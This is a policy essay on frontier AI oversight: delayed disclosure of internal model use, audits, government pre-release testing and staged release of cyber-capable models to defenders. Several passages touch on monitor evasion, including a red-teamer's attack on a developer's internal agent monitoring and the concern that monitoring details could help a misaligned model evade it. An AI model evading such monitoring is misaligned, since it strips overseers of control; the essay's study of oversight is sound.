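Larkspur, the invented developer, now plans to sell its new model in California, New York and Europe. It has signed the EU's Code, its revenue makes it a large frontier developer, and it files summaries of internal-use risk on the fifteenth of January, April, July and October.

| Date | What happens | What regulators must receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2026 | Larkspur plans a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks |
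| 11 January 2027 | Training ends | Nothing |
| 15 January | Regular filing date | A summary about Larkspur's older models |
| 18 January | Staff begin using the new model on training code | Nothing |
| 22 February | A test suggests that the model could help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus | Nothing |
| 15 April | Regular filing date | A summary of risk from internal use that covers the new model |
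| 15 July | Regular filing date | Another summary, if there is a new assessment |
| 2 August | Release | Model Report to the AI Office; public transparency report for California and New York |
| 23 August | Last day of any European extension | Full Model Report, if only the interim version arrived on time |

Larkspur does not have to tell any regulator what the model can do until 94 days after training ends. The Commission has known since September that a large model was coming, but that notice covered only the amount of training computation. Larkspur could extend the delay by choosing to file every six months. If that schedule counted as reasonable, California would first receive information about the risks of the new model's internal use on 15 July, 185 days after training ended.

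Larkspur could disclose the virus test result later than the risks of internal use. California's periodic summary covers risk "resulting from internal use", and Larkspur may decide that its own programmers are not going to make a virus. It would then treat the result as a risk from future customers and report it in the transparency report on 2 August, 161 days after the test. A careful lawyer might tell Larkspur to include the result in the April summary anyway, since an employee could misuse the model or a thief could steal it. But the company makes that decision, and nobody outside knows that it has to make one.

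If Larkspur cancelled the release, it would never have to publish a transparency report on the model. Staff could keep using the model, and the periodic summaries would be the only required reports on its risks unless an incident occurred. Incident reports have separate, much shorter deadlines.

Voluntary promises can shorten the wait. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports, for example, also cover some unreleased models. But a developer that wanted to hide the virus result is unlikely to make such a promise, or might interpret it narrowly, so the gap in the law matters most for the companies the public has most reason to worry about.

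The simplest fix would be to require developers to give notice within a fixed number of days after they first use a frontier model internally, or after a test result passes a threshold in their framework. Larkspur would then have reported its staff's use of the model in January and the worrying biology result in February or March, without having to decide which kind of user posed the danger.

### What a useful report would contain

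Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies exactly what a developer should disclose about internal use. A developer could therefore send anything from a page of reassurance to a hundred pages of test logs. Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

To describe capabilities, a developer would report how the internal model is related to its public ones and how the internal model scores on tests relevant to automating AI research. It would also report what share of its inference (the computing used to run models rather than train them) goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the month before publication. A sudden rise in that share could be an early sign that the developer has handed over more of its research to AI. The paper suggests updating the benchmark scores every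 90 days or after each major model update, whichever comes sooner. The second condition would have helped in Larkspur's case, because it requires new scores when the model changes, regardless of the filing date.

The questions about usage cover which tasks the models perform, how long they run without a human steering them, and what share of changes to the training pipeline human experts review. This last figure may be the most useful on the list. Benchmark scores need interpretation, and the paper notes that the strongest models may be close to the maximum on some tests. If a developer reports that expert review has fallen from 80% of changes to 20%, a regulator can see fairly clearly that humans have less control over the pipeline, though the figure doesn't show how careful the reviews are.

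On safety mitigations and governance, the developer would explain how it monitors its models and whether it has tried to get one to evade that monitoring. It would also state which uses it forbids, how many employees have access, and what it plans to do if it sees worrying behaviour.

There are good reasons not to publish all of this. Details of the monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. News that a rival has moved half of its computing power to internal research could make other developers rush to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public short summaries and sending the sensitive parts to regulators or to outside experts under confidentiality agreements. They argue that this deals with most of the risk, and it probably does for trade secrets. They concede that it cannot protect a developer from a regulator who dislikes what it reads, but that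 is a weak reason to withhold the information from the regulator.

Anthropic has already published some of this information about its Mythos model. It reported wide internal use late in the model's development, a large advance in cyber capability and an average fourfold rise in staff productivity. This shows that a developer can disclose such information before a general release without obvious serious harm. However, Anthropic produced the information itself and chose what to publish.

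Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, wants to make this kind of disclosure mandatory. In October 2026 it proposed a framework that would give the federal government a closer look at how firms use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), details how such a system might work. The system would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

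ARI borrows from US securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly reports and promptly disclose important changes. AI developers would report each quarter on how far they had automated their research, and would report any material change within four business days of discovering it. The main figures would be ones an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power that autonomous work uses and the share of AI outputs that a human examines. Developers could add their own estimates of the human hours saved, but only as a supplement.

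Each filing would also report whether human oversight worked in practice, including whether a supervisor could stop an AI system's output before it was used in other work, and whether outputs arrived slowly enough for a person to check each one. These questions are better than asking whether a human is "in the loop", because that phrase also describes a tired engineer who approves 900 changes in an afternoon.

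The filings would be confidential, but summaries of their material on safety, evaluation and oversight would be public. ARI would penalise developers for knowingly false statements but never for a truthful disclosure alone. That protection should make developers more willing to report bad news, although a filing could still lead to an examination and stricter reporting duties.

ARI gives a good reason for acting early: as AI systems do more of the research, fewer people inside the company will understand it well enough to describe it to a regulator. The weak part of the plan is measurement. Thousands of agents running pointless experiments would look more alarming in the filing than one agent that found a much better training method, because the single agent might use far less computing power. A slow rise in automation might also never produce a single "material change", though the quarterly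 reports should reveal it. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* also recommends that Congress require incident reporting, whistleblower protections, and transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research.

### What an audit can add

A developer that summarizes its own risk assessment decides what to leave out. A regulator needs more than the summary to check for omissions, but an auditor with access to the records can look for them.

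Larkspur wrote in its April filing, "A member of staff reviews every change that the model makes to training code." An auditor could test this claim by drawing 60 of those changes at random and asking for the record of each review. If 5% of all the changes had gone through without review, the chance that all 60 had records would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. A few days' work would therefore have about a 95% chance of exposing the false claim. However, the sample can include only changes that Larkspur logged. If the model can make unlogged changes, somebody has to test the monitoring system itself.

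Charnock and colleagues describe a test of this kind by an outsider. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. He found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic did not know about and so could not have included in a summary of its risks.

ARI distinguishes between compliance, which is whether a developer follows its framework, and adequacy, which is whether the framework is good enough. Illinois has chosen to require audits of compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and from 1 January 2028 it will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission these audits annually from independent auditors and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

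An audit of this kind will catch a developer that skips a test it promised to run, but will do little about one that promised hardly anything. It may even reward vagueness, since a company can hardly fail an audit on a statement that it "may" do more testing. ARI proposes that the federal government set minimum standards for the frameworks and judge for itself whether each framework is adequate, even if private auditors take over much of the compliance work. This would prevent developers from passing audits by promising little, provided that the government could hire people able to make that judgement.

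Auditors also need access to the evidence. The EU Code already requires signatories to ensure that qualified independent evaluators have adequate access, information and time. MINT Lab cites Carly Tryens, writing on the website of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing. She argues that such rules require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them. She favours enclaves, which are protected computing environments that give an auditor deep access to sensitive material without requiring the developer to hand everything over. Enclaves would weaken the most common excuse for a shallow audit, that a deeper one would put the model's weights at risk.

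Who should pick the auditor is a harder problem. In 2026 the White House and several leading developers agreed to a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, under which each company hires an external auditor to check its internal controls. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the companies' freedom to choose an auditor without a government licence, arguing that licensing could make the system rigid. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks its public promise.

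An auditor of frontier developers has perhaps half a dozen possible clients, so losing one over a harsh report would hurt its business. ARI would route the fees through a fund that the regulator runs, cap the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from any one developer, and make auditors rotate. If private auditors eventually did most of the compliance work, the developer would choose one for each area of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. This is more cumbersome than the voluntary arrangement and would cost more, but it gives auditors less reason to be lenient.

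California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, which would help a regulator notice if the same firm kept producing generous reports. Neither AB 1405's registry nor SB 53 creates a duty to hire a registered auditor. SB 53 requires a large developer only to describe its approach to outside assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, so a developer could comply by truthfully reporting that none did.

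## Giving government testers access before release

Government testers can run the model and watch what it does, whereas auditors work mostly from a developer's records. Developers give American and British testers this access voluntarily. What the testers learn depends heavily on which version of the model the developer provides and how long they have it.

### The agreements

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated the two older ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release and do research with the developers, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement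 from its parent institute, NIST. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that all five major American developers now take part, but its count leaves out Meta. It adds that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. Lawmakers had drafted bills to grant it that standing, but none had passed, so a later administration could drop the agreements or close the centre.

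The original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic promised government testers access to "major new models" before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Someone therefore has to decide when an improved model counts as a major new one. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on developers' consent, and it has not asked for more power. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), it wrote that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to help the industry develop technical standards.

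### What the testers receive

According to NIST, developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, similar to those OpenAI uses in its own tests. Testers who see only a refusal cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or its safeguards stopped it.

Testers also need the release version to find out whether its safeguards work. Before Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

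Developers may keep changing a model until shortly before release. Testers who start early may therefore evaluate a weaker model than the one customers get, but testing late leaves little time to fix any problems found. A sensible agreement would let testers start early and test again if the model improved much afterwards.

Testers also need a record of how the model reached its results. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether it booked the right flight, but the agent might do that and still make a huge mistake along the way. Testers would find the mistake only by looking at every step the agent took. Reviewing each step takes much longer than checking an answer, and there is still no standard process for it.

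The CAISI agreements allow testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. Classified tests can draw on knowledge that the government would not give a company, such as details of weapons or of weaknesses in government networks. But the developer's engineers may not have clearance to read the results. They might learn that the model did something worrying but not what it did, which would make the problem hard to fix.

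### What comes back to the developer

NIST says the agreements are meant to support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". The testers give the developer their findings, and the developer decides whether to strengthen the safeguards, restrict access, postpone the release or proceed as planned. NIST's description doesn't mention any role for CAISI in that decision.

To act on a finding, the developer needs to know which version of the model the testers used, what they asked it to do and how often it succeeded. If the testers got past a safeguard, the developer also needs enough detail to repeat what they did. A score alone would be nearly useless to the people fixing the model, though it might help an official decide how concerned to be.

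### The June order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models early. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to prepare a classified set of tests for cyber ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The tests would include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. Through the framework, developers could have a model assessed, give the government access to it and help choose the "trusted partners" that would get it next.

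The order allows for access up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. News reports often describe this as up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer that offered three days would still be within the terms. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware. Trump had called off an initial signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

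The order covers only cyber ability. A model that was poor at breaking into computers but could help someone make a biological virus would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI's evaluations also cover biological and chemical risks, so its agreements may matter more for those dangers than the order does.

The White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It also withheld the testing metrics and the date when companies would start using them (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that day that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results or say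 who had taken part. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that the company had submitted Astra, the model it had declared Critical for cyber ability, for government testing and that the process was "productive". Outsiders cannot tell from this what the government tested, how long it had the model or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

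### What ten attempts can settle

AISI publishes some of its results, which show how much a government test can establish. In April 2026, AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported on a model that Anthropic had opened only to selected organisations. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. According to the report, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10.

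These counts are so small that luck could affect them a good deal. The true success rate is the share of attempts the model would complete if AISI repeated the test very many times. A 95% interval is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result.

| Mythos Preview version | Completed attempts | Observed rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported in April | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
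| Reported in May | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |

The intervals overlap too much for these two results alone to show that the newer version is better. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60%. Running that many attempts would be expensive, since each could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

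Other evidence does suggest a real improvement. The newer version completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. AISI also counts the steps a model completes, which gives more information than recording only success or failure. The April version averaged 22 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

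For some decisions, the exact success rate hardly matters, because one fair success is enough to show that a model can carry out the whole attack, and an attacker can usually try again. Failures are much weaker evidence, since a model that failed all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of about 31%. A developer should therefore be slow to treat a short run of failures as proof that its model is safe.

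The intervals also don't measure how closely the simulation resembles a real network. The model started with access to the network and faced no active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems in these conditions, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. More attempts on the same simulation would not answer that question, and AISI is building tests with active defences.

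Officials who planned their defences around the April result were planning for a model that Anthropic had already improved by May. If an agreement lets testers examine a model only once, they cannot measure later improvements, however good that first test was.

### No power to stop a release

Under the June order, the developer chooses the release date and the government cannot delay it. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary process could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models or the review is too short to find problems.

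Supporters of a voluntary process can reply that it makes developers more candid. A company may be more willing to hand over a model without safeguards, and to point out its worrying features, if testers cannot use their findings to block a product. A licensing system could also delay models that defenders need. These points are reasonable, but they apply least to a company that refuses to take part, and even a cooperative company has a commercial reason to play down a poor test result.

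Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could still stop a model. On 12 June, it directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure it complied. It understood that the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details and that the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

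The government did not publish or explain the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately notify a company by letter that an activity needs an export licence. It has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chip technology to China, but an order covering every foreign national was unprecedented. The department ended the suspension on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the Commerce Secretary's explanation that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion, meaning that the models might reach people who should not have them.

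The US government and AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards for weeks. It is unclear whether they had seen the technique that caused the alarm. If they had, the government changed its mind about a known weakness after the launch. Otherwise, the tests missed something that others soon found, as any test of limited length is likely to do. Either way, taking part in the voluntary process did not protect Anthropic from a sudden recall.

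Anthropic itself has called for a legal power to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law might let testers delay a release for a short, fixed period if they gave the developer written reasons, and a court could review any extension. This would give the government more power than it has under the June order, and the developer would know what it had to fix.

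### How much needs to be secret

There are good reasons to keep test questions and detailed results secret. A developer that knows the questions might train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score would then mean little. OpenAI worried about this with one of Astra's tests. Detailed results could also help an attacker find weaknesses.

These reasons do not justify hiding the whole framework. The government could publish who may request a test, how long it lasts, how a developer can dispute the result and which companies took part, without revealing any test questions. AISI's reports on Mythos Preview give success rates and the limits of the tests without giving instructions for an attack.

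Secrecy is a bigger problem when one body both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director does both, with no outside expert able to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, but without it an error in a secret test could go unnoticed for years.

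### A small centre

CAISSI, as CAISI is now called, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. If it spent all of that on 20 evaluations, each would get $500,000, but it also has to pay for research and standards work. A frontier developer can spend far more than $500,000 testing a single model.

The centre has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job after four days in spring 2026. Tom's Hardware links his removal to White House concerns about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up equity in the company to take the post. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the centre had only an acting director, the head of its parent institute.

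The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political appointees could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

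The centre might get the staff it needs and also learn which findings are unwelcome. The halt in publishing seems more worrying than the new reporting line. If the centre published regularly, outsiders could compare its results with those of AISI and the developers, and interference would be easier to notice.

The United States may be able to do more than the budget suggests, because the NSA has its own experts and the June order gives it the leading role. But the NSA's skills are most relevant to cyberattacks, and a larger NSA programme would do little to test a model's biology skills or keep the public informed.

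### American testers first

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Politico. An American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the account to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

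Anthropic had not given AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but said the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested Astra before its release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to models that the two companies launched on 22 September, though neither company had confirmed the link when Kelly wrote.

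The American official said the request was established policy for every new frontier model. AISI had taken part in testing both Fable 5 and Astra before release, but this fits the official's account if American testers went first each time.

The American argument has some merit. A model that is good at finding flaws could find them in US government systems, and each additional organisation that holds a version without safeguards is another target for thieves. The developer can reduce the risk of theft by letting AISI run the model remotely instead of sending the weights abroad.

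How much testing time AISI loses under the policy depends on how long the American review takes. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, finishes a model 30 days before its trusted partners are due to get it. If American testers use all 30 days and AISI has to wait, AISI gets no time with the model before the partners do. If the Americans clear the model for sharing in a week, AISI gets 23 days. If both test at the same time, each gets 30 days, and they can compare results while there is still time to act on them.

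The public also learns less if AISI comes second to the American centre for access, because AISI still publishes results and the American centre has stopped. In response to the reports, the British government said that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" and that it was working closely with the United States. It can do little more, since AISI has no right to demand access to a model.

### The European Union's powers

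The EU can require developers to give it access to their models. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The office can request access to the model and its source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to help. If the evaluation raises a serious concern, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses access can be fined.

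| | United States | Britain | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basis for testing | Agreements with developers and a voluntary framework | Developers' consent | The AI Act |
| Can it demand access? | Not under the agreements or the June order | No | Yes |
| When does testing happen? | Before and after release | Usually before release | No fixed period before release |
| Can it restrict a model? | Not through the testing process, though it used export controls in June | No | Yes, on the European market |

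The AI Office's powers may come too late to address some risks. The Act gives the office no fixed period to test a model before release, and most of its duties fall on companies that put models on the European market. It is unclear whether the office could insist on testing a model that a Californian developer was using only internally. A developer could also avoid an evaluation by not offering the model in Europe, though it would give up a large market.

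The AI Office also needs people who can run difficult tests and understand the results. AISI has spent three years building such a team. A legal right to examine a model is much less useful if the office has to learn how to do it during its first serious case.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for an extended period, instead of receiving a nearly finished model shortly before launch. The evaluator could watch how staff use a new model, read the results of failed tests and ask why the company had changed its assessment of a risk. AISI wrote in October that risks were emerging earlier, during development, so embedded evaluators could catch problems that a test just before release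 would miss.

The arrangement has a weakness because the company invites the evaluators in and can ask them to leave. The Associated Press noted in November that both chief executives were promoting the work of independent evaluation firms, but that the companies could limit those firms' access or stop using their evaluations. Evaluators who want another contract also face the same commercial pressure as auditors.

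The firmest dates since the pledges seem to come from a separate agreement, the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. It includes internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December the companies met the White House task force on advanced AI and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

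Hiring an auditor would not by itself fulfil the September pledges, because an auditor may visit periodically to check whether the controls work, whereas an embedded evaluator should be there when staff decide what a worrying result means. Anthropic and OpenAI could make their promise easier to judge by publishing the evaluators' terms, including which models and records evaluators can see and whether they can publish without the company's permission. Requiring the company to give public reasons for ending an evaluator's access would make it harder to remove one for writing an unwelcome report.

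## Giving defenders access before everyone else

A government test can show that a model is able to break into computer networks, but somebody still has to make those networks safer. A developer can help by letting the people who maintain important software use the model before the public does. This is called staged release, and it suits cyber abilities well because they are as useful to defenders as to attackers.

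### How a staged release works

The developer first chooses who gets early access. Makers of widely used software are an obvious choice because one fix to an operating system protects everyone who installs it. The developer then sets conditions, such as what recipients may do with the model, which of their staff may use it and whom they may tell about the results. The recipients search their code for flaws and fix what they find. Later the developer widens access, perhaps because its safeguards have improved or because rivals are about to release similar models.

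Each new recipient can fix more software but also gives attackers another possible way to reach the model. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use the model, the chance that at least one does so is about 5% with 50 recipients and about 18% with 200. The developer can limit the damage by keeping the model on its own computers or a cloud provider's, so that an attacker who steals a password can use the model only until someone closes the account.

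### Project Glasswing

In February 2026, Anthropic began using an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source software for flaws. By early April, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

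News of Mythos Preview leaked in March. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access for defensive work. These included eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so they may have been just starting their searches when the news leaked. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public, because it still had to develop safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. It offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

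It is unclear when the government learned of the model. Anthropic wrote only that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials. Forecast International's *Anthropic's "Mythos" Strikes Fear in the Hearts of Cyber Defenders* mentions reports that the company had briefed senior officials at CISA and CAISI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell also reportedly met large banks urgently to discuss the banks' defences. None of these accounts gives the date of the first briefing, so outsiders cannot work out how long Anthropic took to notify the government. They also cannot tell whether officials received more than the public did.

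At first, participants had to keep their discoveries confidential, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. An Anthropic spokeswoman said partners had asked for this, Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* reports. Companies understandably want to keep quiet about holes in their own products, but smaller organisations may be running the same code. In May, Anthropic began letting partners share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure practices. Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks. He also encouraged OpenAI and other competitors to do something similar, according to Quartz (2026).

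On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The main criterion was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of the new partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly got access too (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

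According to the June issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted defenders a week later, and the US government suspended it three days after that. The suspension ended access for defenders as well as everyone else.

### Many flaws, few fixes

On 22 May, Anthropic reported in its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The figure is based on what partners told Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check most of it because the details stay private until users have had time to install patches. Some partners have given their own evidence. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

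Anthropic reported that in its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these by May. About 91% were real, but only 62% were both real and as serious as the model had estimated.

Fixing the flaws has been much slower than finding them. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security company that sells information about vulnerabilities, has tracked the fixes since April. In September he published a count based on Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that his count had reached 217 by November. The October figures below come partly from a survey of 33 organisations, as Punto Informatico's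 *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* explains. The early November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Flaws | Fixes | Who counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 May | 530 serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers | 75 | Anthropic |
| 8 September | 26,153 findings | 202 | Garrity |
| 6 October | About 135,000 found by partners and Anthropic | More than 9,300 patches | Anthropic |
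| 2 November | 5,087 open-source flaws reported to maintainers | 629 | Anthropic |
| 11 November | Thousands reported | 217 | Garrity |

The rows count different things, so they don't show a trend. Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic looks for such fixes itself, which may explain part of the gap between its count and Garrity's. Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the open-source flaws it had reported.

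CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports Anthropic's view that the true number is at least five times higher than the October total. That may be right, but the organisations that answered the survey could be the ones that used the model most, in which case multiplying their results would exaggerate the total.

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most maintainers still had time before the disclosure deadline, some patches had no advisory, and the people who fix open-source software were already overloaded. The first reason has become weaker since then, but the third has not. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes another open-source contributor, Jeremy Stanley, describing "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

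Companies that search their own code seem to do better at fixing the flaws they find. Anthropic reported that customers had used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those customers had paid staff fixing code they owned, whereas volunteer maintainers have to work through strangers' reports in their spare time. This is a good reason to choose recipients who can repair the software as well as search it. It also suggests that money for maintainers may protect more people than another scan would. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), though the fund consists of credits for using Claude.

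### OpenAI's approach with Astra

OpenAI also has a programme for defenders, called Daybreak. In May, OpenAI gave them GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model it had not released to the public, according to The Hacker News (2026).

With Astra, OpenAI relied more on safeguards than on withholding the model. Selected organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days. The general version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI plans to offer looser safeguards to more defenders through Daybreak. According to the September issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), OpenAI had narrowed who could test the model.

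This approach gets a new model to ordinary customers sooner, but everyone else's safety depends on the model's refusals working. Astra did not refuse every forbidden request in OpenAI's tests, and an attacker can keep trying. Mythos Preview had no public version for attackers to try. Defenders also had more time, since the Glasswing announcement came 63 days before the June release of Fable 5, a public model from the same family with added safeguards.

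By October Anthropic had moved closer to OpenAI's approach. It merged Glasswing into a larger Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved users its latest models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Main use | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
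| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, with up to 25 users | None; the US government takes part in the review |

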